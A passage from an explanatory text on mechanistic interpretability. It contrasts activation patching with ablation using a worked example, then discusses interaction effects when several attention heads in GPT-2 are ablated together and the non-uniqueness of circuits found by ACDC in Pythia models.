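$$c_i(x_A)-c_i(x_B),$$

while ablating the component changes it by $-c_i(x_B)$. The patch depends on how much the contribution differs between the two inputs, and the ablation depends only on its size at $x_B$. Neither quantity limits the other.

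In Khemais's example, every component contributes 1 on $x_A$ and −½ on $x_B$, and the score on $x_B$ is −1. With three components, the fixed part has to be ½.

| Intervention on $x_B$ | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1 | B |
| Patch any one component | ½ + 1 − ½ − ½ = ½ | A |
| Ablate any one component | ½ + 0 − ½ − ½ = −½ | B |
| Ablate all three | ½ | A |

Patching alone would suggest that each component controls the decision, while ablating components one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. No later component has compensated for the ablations, so an ablation can have no visible effect even in a network without self-repair. Mean ablation also leaves the decision unchanged. If the two kinds of input are equally common, each component's mean contribution is ¼, and replacing one contribution with that mean gives a score of −¼, which still selects rule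 B.

The theorem assumes that contributions add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. Real networks often violate these assumptions, and in Khemais's tests on small trained transformers, the theory's predictions were generally less accurate when the ablated components interacted more. One of these networks showed a milder form of the contrast. Patching one feedforward layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, but after Khemais ablated the same layer, the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly. The ablation removed only selected directions from the layer's weights, so removing the whole layer might have had a larger effect.

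Ablating components together can also have less effect than their separate results suggest. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on sentences containing unrelated names. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the "John and Mary" circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.7, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With every head replaced, the model has no information about the original names, so its preference probably falls to around zero. The larger drop would then mean that the model favors the wrong name when only the circuit's heads are replaced.

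Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group of components equals the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Two components have only one interaction term, but 26 heads have about 67 million, which is too many to measure. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, such as components that seem to do the same job.

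### Many circuits that work equally well

If several components or connections can do the same job, a search for a circuit may have many correct answers. Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of it again, and must supply the next word. They used five sets of words, four covering different frequency bands from rare to common and one mixed. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

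Every circuit did the task better than all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. A random set would come first among 101 only about 1% of the time, so the circuits clearly contain something useful. But this baseline was easy to beat, because the random edges didn't have to connect and many of the sets probably couldn't carry information from the input to the output. The circuits also passed a test of necessity, in which ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six.

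The circuits still weren't unique. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test questions. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one word set also helped with the others. Adding them to the edges that all five circuits shared raised accuracy on the other sets, and this gain was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own set, depending on the model.

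With resampling, the small advantage of roughly two to three percentage points on a circuit's own word set was statistically significant. It vanished with zero ablation and wasn't significant with mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues suggest that resampling produced it. This explanation is less convincing than their main result. Zero ablation reduced the three larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at about five to seven points, but too uncertain to be significant.

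Results also depended on whether the test kept only a circuit's selected edges or every outgoing connection from its components. Keeping every connection raised accuracy by up to 85 points for the edges that all five circuits shared. But edge-level testing had raised the scores of the "John and Mary" circuit, so neither method always gives higher scores.

As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected the difference, which shows that it can find separate mechanisms and strengthens the case that the circuits for rare and common words do the same thing. For the copying task, the more stable result was the set of edges that appeared for at least three of the five word sets. Those edges alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits'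 performance in every model except the smallest.
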